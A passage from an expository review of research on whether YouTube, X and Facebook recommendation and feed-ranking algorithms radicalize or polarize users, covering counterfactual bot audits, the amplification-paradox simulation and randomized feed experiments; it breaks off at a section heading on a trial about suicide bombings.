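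Panel studies have the opposite gap. They record what the man watched, but not what he would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) described this problem and tried to estimate the missing half of the comparison. The team included several people who had worked on the 2021 panel study, as well as Horta Ribeiro.

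### Four bots with one past

The researchers again used Nielsen's desktop panel, this time with data from 87,988 Americans whose browsing it had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They took people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, cut their records into stretches of 120 consecutive videos, and chose 125 stretches, which they call "focal users". Of these, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels, whom the researchers split into light, medium and heavy viewers. The 93 stretches came from at most 90 people, so some people supplied more than one. Stretches from far-right viewers made up about 1 percent of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained only one or two.

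For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the first 60 videos in the same order. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. Then they parted ways:

- The control bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
- The second bot always took the up-next video, the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- The third picked at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations.
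- The fourth picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations, so the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most focal users, for a total of 1,304 bot runs. The four bots have the same viewing history from the first half, so any systematic difference between them in the second half must come from how they choose videos.

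### Experienced minus algorithmic partisanship

To compare the bots, the researchers gave each channel a partisan score, negative for left and positive for right, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. They count anything within 0.08 of zero as center, 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and anything higher as far right. As in Haroon's audit, "far right" is a position on a statistical scale rather than a judgment about a particular video. The scores agree reasonably well with earlier lists of left- and right-wing channels, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

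They then define a user's preference as what is left over after subtracting what the recommendations alone would have delivered:

preference = partisanship the user experienced − partisanship of the algorithmic path

Suppose the control bot's last 60 videos average +0.18 and the up-next bot's average +0.10. The preference is the difference, +0.08. The person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have led him to, so the researchers would say the recommender had a moderating effect. If the up-next bot had averaged +0.22 instead, the preference would be −0.04, and the recommendations would have led him further right than his own choices did.

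| How the bot chose | Estimated preference | Range | Share of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-next video | +0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 36% |
| Random sidebar video | +0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 20% |
| Random homepage video | +0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 59% |

All three estimates are positive, so the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate, followed by the up-next video and then the rest of the sidebar. A viewer who lets autoplay run therefore sees less partisan videos than one who picks from further down the sidebar.

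These estimates are the constant terms of a regression that adjusts for what each person had been watching, not plain averages. The ranges look very narrow for 125 histories, probably because the regression counts each of the 60 steps as an observation. The signs of the estimates are more reliable than their exact values.

The gap was much larger for heavy viewers of the far right. Each additional far-right video among the 60 that the bots had copied raised the up-next preference by 0.003, so two people whose histories differed by 20 such videos would differ by about 0.06, twice the basic estimate. The results were similar when the researchers tested far-left viewers, and when the bots copying the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to the three channels those people visited most. The gap did not change as the bots progressed through the second half, so there was no sign of a gradual shift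 over 60 videos.

The finding about heavy viewers is partly arithmetic. If someone's last 60 videos were mostly far-right, his average is already near the end of the scale, and almost anything YouTube could suggest would pull it toward zero. That presumably includes cooking and football videos, so a bot that moves from politics to other topics counts as more moderate even if it is never shown an opposing view.

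The 32 centrist histories matter more for the accusation that YouTube radicalizes ordinary people. For them, the control bots and the other bots had nearly the same results. In an earlier version released under the same title, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reported an effect size below 0.2 for the difference, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. So the recommender had a moderating effect on people who were already extreme and very little effect on centrists. The main experiment had no separate group of mainstream conservatives, although the pipeline theory is largely about them.

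The bot experiment also helps explain why people in the 2021 panel who binged on far-right videos later watched more of them. Each bot first copied a real person's viewing, including any binge. After bursts of three or four far-right videos, the real people went on to watch more partisan material than the bots that followed recommendations. This suggests that the binges were a sign of growing interest, and that YouTube did not respond to them by recommending too many similar videos.

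The bots imitated real viewing imperfectly, compressing several months of it into two or three days and playing each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. They ran in early 2023, so the results cover only the system YouTube had after its 2019 changes. The viewing histories also came only from desktop computers. A similar test on phones may be feasible, since *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to clone accounts on TikTok's mobile app, though it uses the method to test whether controls over the feed work. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) still calls the evidence on YouTube's modern recommender mixed, with several studies finding a moderating effect.

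### How long the recommender remembers

YouTube may keep suggesting extreme videos to people who have lost interest in them. To measure how long this lasts, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy 44 medium and heavy far-right histories, some for 30 videos and some for 120, and then switch to a centrist viewer's history. They defined the "forgetting time" as the number of videos a bot had to watch after the switch before its recommendations looked like a centrist's.

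After the bot switched to centrist videos and watched about 30 of them, its sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those of someone who had never watched far-right videos. This was true whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before the switch. The average homepage recommendation also became roughly neutral after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and they persisted longer when the bot had watched more far-right videos.

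Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, got a more worrying result from a smaller experiment. In May 2021 they ran 20 new Google accounts, five for each of four viewing strategies, and looked at the top 20 homepage recommendations after every video. One group watched random conspiracy videos, and by the end of 15 videos, up to 42 percent of its recommendations were conspiracy videos. Another group always watched the video on its own homepage that was most likely to be a conspiracy video, and after seven videos the share of conspiracy videos in its recommendations had reached 58 percent.

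All these accounts then watched 15 ordinary videos. The share of conspiracy recommendations fell only slowly, and at most of the steps it stayed significantly above the level for accounts that had never watched a conspiracy video. The researchers conclude that this pattern is much harder to reverse than to create.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Fifteen videos is only half the number that Hosseinmardi's team found it took for sidebar recommendations to stop reflecting earlier viewing. Schellingerhout's team measured the homepage, where Hosseinmardi's team also found that old interests linger. The 2021 accounts were also new, so YouTube had no other viewing history to use, whereas a real person's homepage also reflects years of watching things like music and repair tutorials. Each group had only five accounts, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

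Someone who watches five videos a day would get through thirty in under a week. But the bots in both experiments never went back to the kind of video they had watched before the switch. A man who is trying to give up conspiracy videos and sees two on his homepage every evening has to resist them each time, and whenever he gives in, he adds to the viewing history that YouTube uses to recommend more.

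### The copied history already contained recommendations

Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the missing counterfactual as what a user would have viewed without algorithmic recommendations. The control bot in the main experiment doesn't show this, because it replays 120 videos that a real person watched on YouTube, some of which YouTube had recommended to him. Recommendations he followed years earlier may also have influenced his tastes.

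Here are two invented viewers with identical records.

| | Lifelong extremist | Man whose tastes YouTube changed |
|---|---|---|
| Partisanship if YouTube had never had a recommender | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Partisanship of what he watched | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Partisanship of the bot that follows recommendations | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Preference, by the formula | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Full effect of the recommender on him | 0 | +0.16 |

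The experiment's formula gives both men a preference of +0.08, which implies that the recommender moderates them. But the recommender has no effect on the first man, and it turned the second from a centrist into a viewer of far-right channels. The formula counts the taste he acquired from the recommender as his own preference.

The experiment establishes what would happen if a person with a given history stopped choosing videos and let YouTube choose. From 2023 at least, there is good evidence against the common fear that a viewer who leaves autoplay running will end up watching white nationalist videos. The slower process, in which someone accepts a few suggestions a month and comes to like them, remains untested.

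Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study in general terms how recommenders change users' preferences over time. They train a model on users' past choices and use it to predict how those users' preferences would change under a different recommender. But the users were already using some recommender when they made those choices, so the method can predict how their preferences would change from now on, but not what they would have been without a recommender. The paper proposes a recommender that shows items at random as a stand-in for having none, and calls the changes under it "natural preference shifts".

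In a simulation, a recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement drove all users' preferences toward the same point. A recommender that only tried to satisfy current tastes had a weaker effect in the same direction. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The researchers took the rules for how preferences change from earlier theoretical work, so the simulation shows that a recommender could shift tastes without anyone intending it. They say nobody has yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice.

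*The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an ongoing study in which a browser extension replaces some of YouTube's personalized recommendations with the generic ones a logged-out visitor would see. The plan is for 500 Americans to use the extension for three months, with the replacements assigned at random. The experiment would involve real people and last long enough for their habits to change. However, it would measure the effect of personalization rather than of recommendations as a whole, because participants who get the replacements would still see recommendations. Participants would also bring their old viewing histories with them.

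A 2024 audit of Twitter included accounts that ignored the recommender completely. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the researchers had sock puppets build lists of accounts to follow, some using the "Who to Follow" suggestions and some not. The puppets that didn't use the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. This result depends on the rule the researchers gave those puppets for finding accounts, and people may not find accounts that way.

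Morosini, Cen and colleagues (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026) avoid contaminated histories by studying simulated users who have no history. They ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 American presidential election. A language model controlled each account and played one of 14 characters drawn from census data and a survey of political types. For every post, it decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. The researchers fixed the characters' politics in advance, so no recommender could have formed them.

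Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. Both right-leaning accounts and the others got extra right-leaning posts, while right-leaning accounts got fewer left-leaning ones. So X's recommender seems to add something beyond the user's own preferences, the opposite of what the YouTube bot experiment found. But Morosini and colleagues compared what the two feeds showed, while the YouTube experiment compared what people and bots watched. A feed can contain more of something without the user wanting it or paying attention to it. And because the agents on X could follow people they had met in the ranked feed, that feed also influenced what they saw in the chronological one.

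### Real accounts and assigned clicks

Researchers don't need to copy a user's watch history if the user will take part from their own account. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) recruited YouTube users through Facebook ads in the fall of 2020 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. As the researchers explain in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 527 people each logged in to their own account, opened one of 25 assigned starting videos, and followed one of five rules, such as always clicking on the third recommendation, for 20 steps. The rules removed participants' choice of what to click, but YouTube could still use all its data about them to make recommendations.

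The researchers estimated each video's ideology from its title, tags and description, using a model trained on videos people post in Reddit's political forums. By the last few steps, liberals were getting slightly more liberal recommendations and conservatives slightly more conservative ones, but the two sets overlapped heavily. The range of recommendations narrowed a little over the 20 steps. Everyone's recommendations also drifted to the right, by more than the difference between what liberals and conservatives were shown. In The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), Megan Brown, the lead author, said the recommendations ended up about as conservative as the Wall Street Journal. The researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm favors conservative videos or YouTube has more of them.

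They also looked at each person's path separately and found that 14 of the 527, about 3 percent, had gone down what they called a rabbit hole. They counted a person if the recommendations that person received became more liberal or more conservative than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study, and were narrow, with a variance below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2.

That definition is less demanding than its name suggests. The 95 percent threshold is relative, so some recommendations would pass it even on a site with nothing more extreme than newspaper editorials. A variance of 0.4 is a standard deviation of about 0.63, which allows a fair amount of variety on a scale four points long. It's also unclear how many of the 14 would have clicked on those videos if free to choose.

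Brown told The Markup that these people are outliers, but that 3 percent of everyone on YouTube would be a very large number. She is right to take them seriously, though 14 people from a convenience sample can't support an estimate for the whole country. Chen and colleagues also found 3 percent, but this is a coincidence, because they counted first steps toward alternative or extremist channels over months of free browsing.

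The published version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,639 people from the same season and adds a group who clicked on whatever interested them most. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they chose for themselves, but not when they followed a rule. The researchers now attribute the mild echo chambers mainly to users' behavior. In 2022 they wrote that the algorithm itself pushes people into them, based on a small difference between liberals and conservatives who were all following rules. The change may be due to the larger sample or to comparing Republicans with everyone else rather than liberals with conservatives.

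The video being watched best predicted the next recommendations, followed by the one or two videos before it. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", and it is consistent with the bot experiment, in which sidebar recommendations quickly stopped reflecting earlier viewing. They found no tendency for these paths to become more extreme in the direction of the user's own politics.

The study has some of the same limits as the bots. Both groups clicked on recommendations, so neither shows what people would watch without any, and the accounts had already been shaped by years of earlier suggestions. It also covers only a single session that started from an assigned video, which is not how most YouTube sessions begin. But real accounts and copied histories also have different weaknesses, and with both methods, viewers' own choices account for more of the partisan difference than the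 recommendations do.

### How audits and panels can both be right

Several audits found that a bot that follows recommendations gets more extreme videos, but the panels found that real people seldom reach such videos that way. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows with a simulation that both findings can be true of the same system.

Their model has 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Each video has a certain utility for each user, meaning how much the user would like it. Far-right videos have high utility for a small group and almost none for everyone else. The recommender knows nothing about politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing is most similar to yours and scores every video by how many of them have watched it, counting the most similar users more heavily:

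score = (total similarity of the neighbors who watched the video) / (total similarity of all the neighbors)

If your three neighbors have similarities to you of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, a video that the first and third have watched scores (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.7. The recommender offers each user 20 videos at a time.

In the first simulation, users choose among the 20 videos at random, like the bots in an audit. Wherever they start, they get more and more far-left and far-right recommendations. For users who start with one far-right video, the far-right share rises from about 13 percent at the first step to about 17 percent at the twentieth. Far-right videos make up 75 of the 600, or 12.5 percent, so the share starts barely above chance and ends about a third above it.

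In the second simulation, users are more likely to pick videos with higher utility for them. Suppose a moderate viewer is offered 3 far-right videos and 17 others, and each of the others has ten times the utility for her. A bot picks a far-right video 3 times in 20, or 15 percent of the time, while she picks one 3 times in 173, or less than 2 percent. The recommender then uses her picks to match her with other moderates and offers her fewer far-right videos next time. In the simulation, users who started in the center were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely chose them.

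Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also asked how much of each topic users would watch without a recommender, choosing from the whole catalog according to their tastes. Viewing of extreme videos never exceeded this level in any group, including the far right's own fans, and on average it fell below it, so the researchers say that the recommender "deamplifies" these videos. Fans who can't satisfy their demand through recommendations would turn to subscriptions and outside websites, which is where Chen and colleagues found them. The result doesn't depend on the videos' politics, because the model treats them like any other niche interest.

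There is some evidence from real sites that users turn down part of what recommenders show them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news stories a recommender had shown people with the ones they clicked on, and the clicked stories were less diverse. People click on fewer stories than they see, which would narrow the range anyway, but correcting for this removed only part of the difference.

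The model explains the paradox convincingly, but it is a poor guide to how much harm recommenders do. Its creators compare it to an existence proof, because they ran it with one set of plausible numbers to show that such a system is possible. Users' utilities never change in the model, so no recommendation can give anyone a new taste. The baseline is also unrealistic, because a viewer who chooses from the whole catalog has to know that every video exists, and without a recommender nobody does. In the model, someone who would enjoy a white nationalist's channel but has never heard of it finds it without help. In reality, he might never find it unless it was recommended to him. A real recommender could therefore increase the audience for extreme channels even if it deamplifies them relative to what an all-knowing viewer would watch.

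The result also depends on matching each user with similar people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment with human participants in which the items people chose rose in the ranking shown to later participants. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalization, the choices of people with more extreme views became more popular. Participants with milder views then saw and consumed more of those items. Unlike the simulated moderates, they didn't decline them, probably in part because a high ranking makes an item easier to notice and more tempting to try. The experiment measured what participants consumed, not whether any of them changed their minds.

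## Whether ranked feeds change what people believe

Researchers have randomly assigned users of Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and an imitation of YouTube to different feeds, and have mostly found small effects on political attitudes or no effect. But almost none of these trials measured radicalization. The researchers asked about things like the minimum wage or warmth toward the other party, and only two of the trials described here used support for violence as a main measure.

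### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known trial, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, the researchers gave some volunteers a chronological feed from late September to late December and left others with the usual ranked one.

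Switching users to a chronological feed had large effects on what they saw and did. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet after three months, they did not differ significantly from users who kept the ranked feed in affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

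A chronological feed changes several things at once, and their effects could cancel out. For example, less incivility might make people a little more tolerant while more untrustworthy political content makes them a little less so. Two companion trials are easier to interpret because each changed one thing. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that in the other trial, a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news, but their attitudes didn't become less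 polarized.

These results rule out a large, quick effect, but not a slow one. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of the three Facebook changes on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1. If ranked feeds had caused a third of that rise, spread evenly over ten years, they would have added about 0.37 standard deviations in total, or 0.009 every three months. A trial that can't distinguish 0.03 from zero couldn't detect an effect that small. The institute concludes that the trials were not big enough to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization, though it sees other reasons to doubt that social media has done so.

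### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

For part of this trial, the comparison group had an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that during the experiment Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

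Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, which includes the last 50 or so of the trial's 90 days. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes may explain a considerable portion of that difference.

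As a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is 100, the share in the ranked feed is about 59. Undoing a 24 percent drop raises that to 59/0.76, or about 78, so the ranked feed would still have contained about a fifth less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by ratings of news outlets and the other by reports against the users who posted. It suggests that the emergency changes exaggerated an advantage that Facebook's ranking already had.

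The critique weakens the finding about attitudes less. If the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, even the wider gap did not change attitudes, and a narrower one would have been unlikely to. But the changes may also have made the ranked feed milder than usual in other ways, such as by reducing hostility, in which case the trial could have missed harm that the usual ranking does. Nobody outside Meta can check, because the company has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes.

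Science published the critique with an editorial and a letter from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different alternative to Facebook's ranking might have given different results. But that acknowledgment is about the feed they switched people to, and Bagchi and colleagues object that the ranked feed used for comparison changed during the study.

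### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube

Naijia Liu and colleagues built a website that looks like YouTube so they could control its recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report four experiments, run between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 Americans in total. The first was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

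In the first three experiments, each participant started with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube but changed the mix of recommendations. Some participants got a balanced set, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got a slanted set, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. Participants with strong views always started with a video they agreed with, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before and again right after watching, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

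The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Most differences in opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16 percent of people moved one step to the right on every question, each with five possible answers.

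However, the two groups watched fairly similar videos. The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Each person made up to four choices, so the average difference was between a quarter and a half of one video. A difference that small is unlikely to have changed many people's views on gun control.

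The fourth experiment tested stronger exposure by assigning its 1,032 participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. The sequence either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme, as the rabbit-hole theory describes. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect on opinions than the constant ones. The videos' political slant, liberal or conservative, did affect moderates' opinions, so the method could detect persuasion.

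The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues note that this is long for persuasion research, since the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal was 101 seconds. But it is far less time than Caleb Cain spent watching thousands of videos. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons. That was the right decision, but it means the experiment, which measured views on the minimum wage, didn't test the accusation that recommendations turn people into white nationalists.

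### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the Facebook trials removed something from a ranked feed that people had already been using, often for years. If the ranking had already changed their opinions, removing it for three months might not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, where users in 2023 could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Some were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could switch the ranking on for them.

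YouGov recruited 4,965 active American users of X. About 76 percent had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stick to it. They worked without X's cooperation, so for most participants they had to rely on self-reported compliance. About 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

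Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of views on policy and current events, with a 95 percent range of 0.04 to 0.21. That shift would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The separate effects were 0.11 on policy priorities, 0.08 on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine, where people moved toward the Kremlin's position.

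Switching the ranking off moved the combined measure by only 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero but clearly different from a reversal of 0.12. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, where the estimates were within 0.005 of zero.

The raw figures for all four groups are more revealing than these averages:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
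|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavorable to Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. We would expect this if the ranking shifts opinions fairly quickly and the shift then lasts. It would also mean that the effect levels off, because people who had presumably used the ranked feed for much longer were no more conservative than the newcomers. In that case, multiplying 0.12 by the number of seven-week periods in ten years would overstate the effect over a decade. But the match may be partly a coincidence, since users had chosen their original feeds themselves.

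### Accounts that stay after the ranking has gone

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people follow accounts that the ranking shows them. They first compared the two feeds, using a browser extension that saved the top 100 posts a participant would see in each:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
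| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed contained only two or three more conservative posts per hundred than the chronological feed, and liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. The biggest political change was that the ranked feed had less than half as many posts from news outlets. This probably doesn't explain the change in opinions, because when people switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, they saw many more news posts but their opinions stayed the same.

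The researchers could then check whom 2,387 of the participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. The increase was mostly in follows of conservative activists, with no similar increase for liberal ones. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no difference to whom they followed.

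Following an account also brings its posts into the chronological feed. The researchers estimated that after seven weeks on the ranked feed, people's chronological feeds would contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't switched. Someone who then turned the ranking off would keep getting those posts. This explanation makes sense, and each step has some evidence. But the experiment didn't vary whom people followed, so it can't show that the new accounts changed their opinions. The researchers also didn't switch anyone's ranking on and then off again to see whether the opinions lasted.

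The main caveat is that the two groups differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, whiter and more often college-educated than those on the ranked feed, and they used X more often and more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups alike on such traits, and the results didn't change. They acknowledge that the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. People who seek out a setting to turn the ranking off might also react more strongly when someone turns it back on.

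This caveat affects the claim that the other three-quarters of users had gone through the same change earlier. It doesn't affect the finding that the ranking changed the opinions of people who had been avoiding it, because the researchers assigned those people to their feeds at random. So the paper says that the follow mechanism "helps explain" the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, one of the researchers' employers, says without qualification that the mechanism explains the difference.

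People's existing politics also seem to have mattered. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Yet the ranking altered Democrats' feeds more, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, compared with a rise from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. The people whose opinions changed were therefore mainly those already inclined to agree, which is closer to reinforcement than to conversion.

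The shift toward conservative positions may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention, and that such ranking might favor other politics in another country.

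If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the null results from Facebook and Instagram are weak evidence about what ranking had done to people before 2020. The researchers cite a 2018 experiment in which people were paid to leave Facebook. Leaving reduced their political polarization, but it removed the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. An experiment like the one on X would be hard to run on Facebook because it needs a large group of regular users who have avoided the ranked feed.

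### Moving hostile posts down, and up

Affective polarization changed when researchers targeted hostile posts directly, but not in any of the trials that compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 American users of X install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded.

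A language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as polarizing, and they made up 10.6 percent of an average feed, or about a third of its political posts. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved polarizing posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

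Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, with a range of 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder, with a range of 0.2 to 4.8. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, and also showed that anger changed by about 5 points out of 100. The effect on anger no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

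The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings toward the other party have cooled by about two degrees in three years. A change of that size is large for one week, but the ranges nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The sizes of the two effects are also hard to reconcile. The first group lost 91 percent of its polarizing posts, or almost 10 posts per hundred, while the second group got 23 percent more, or about 2.5 per hundred. If each post had the same influence, the first effect should have been about four times as large as the second, but it was slightly smaller. Perhaps the added posts were more noticeable, or chance made the effects look more alike than they are.

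The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more, but not that X's ranking has this effect, because no participant used a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in the ranked feed. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, while polarizing posts got no more than other political posts. Ranking by engagement would therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts overall.

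Piccardi and colleagues didn't find any significant effect on engagement either. Participants spent about as much time on X as their control groups, and liked and reposted about as much. Seventy-four percent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

### Five other rankings on three platforms

The largest trial of this sort is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for better ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They then tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of these methods:

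- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing some political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to find valuable
- adding news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum

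Together, the five methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Only two methods had significant effects separately. Moving insults down as well as good posts up reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044.

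Piccardi and colleagues found a 2.1-degree change in warmth toward the other party alone. The 1.5-degree change that Stray and colleagues found includes some cooling toward people's own party, so feelings toward opponents must have changed by less than 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues still describe the two results as similar.

There are other reasons not to make too much of the result. It just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. All five methods pointed in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared a single control group. If that group had become unusually polarized by chance, all five would have appeared to reduce polarization.

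However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. It also couldn't influence what anyone posted. The researchers reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, but they haven't tested this.

Changing the ranking reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, especially if they were shown posts that contradicted stereotypes or the extra news that had made people a little less polarized.

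This trial measured something close to radicalization. Participants said how justified it is for members of their party to use violence for political goals, and when it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. The new rankings had no significant effect on the answers. This is mild evidence against the idea that small changes in partisan feeling carry over into support for violence. But it doesn't show that the platforms' own rankings have no such effect. If most participants already rejected violence, their answers had little room to improve, and a change in a few people would barely affect the average.

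### A trial that asked about suicide bombings

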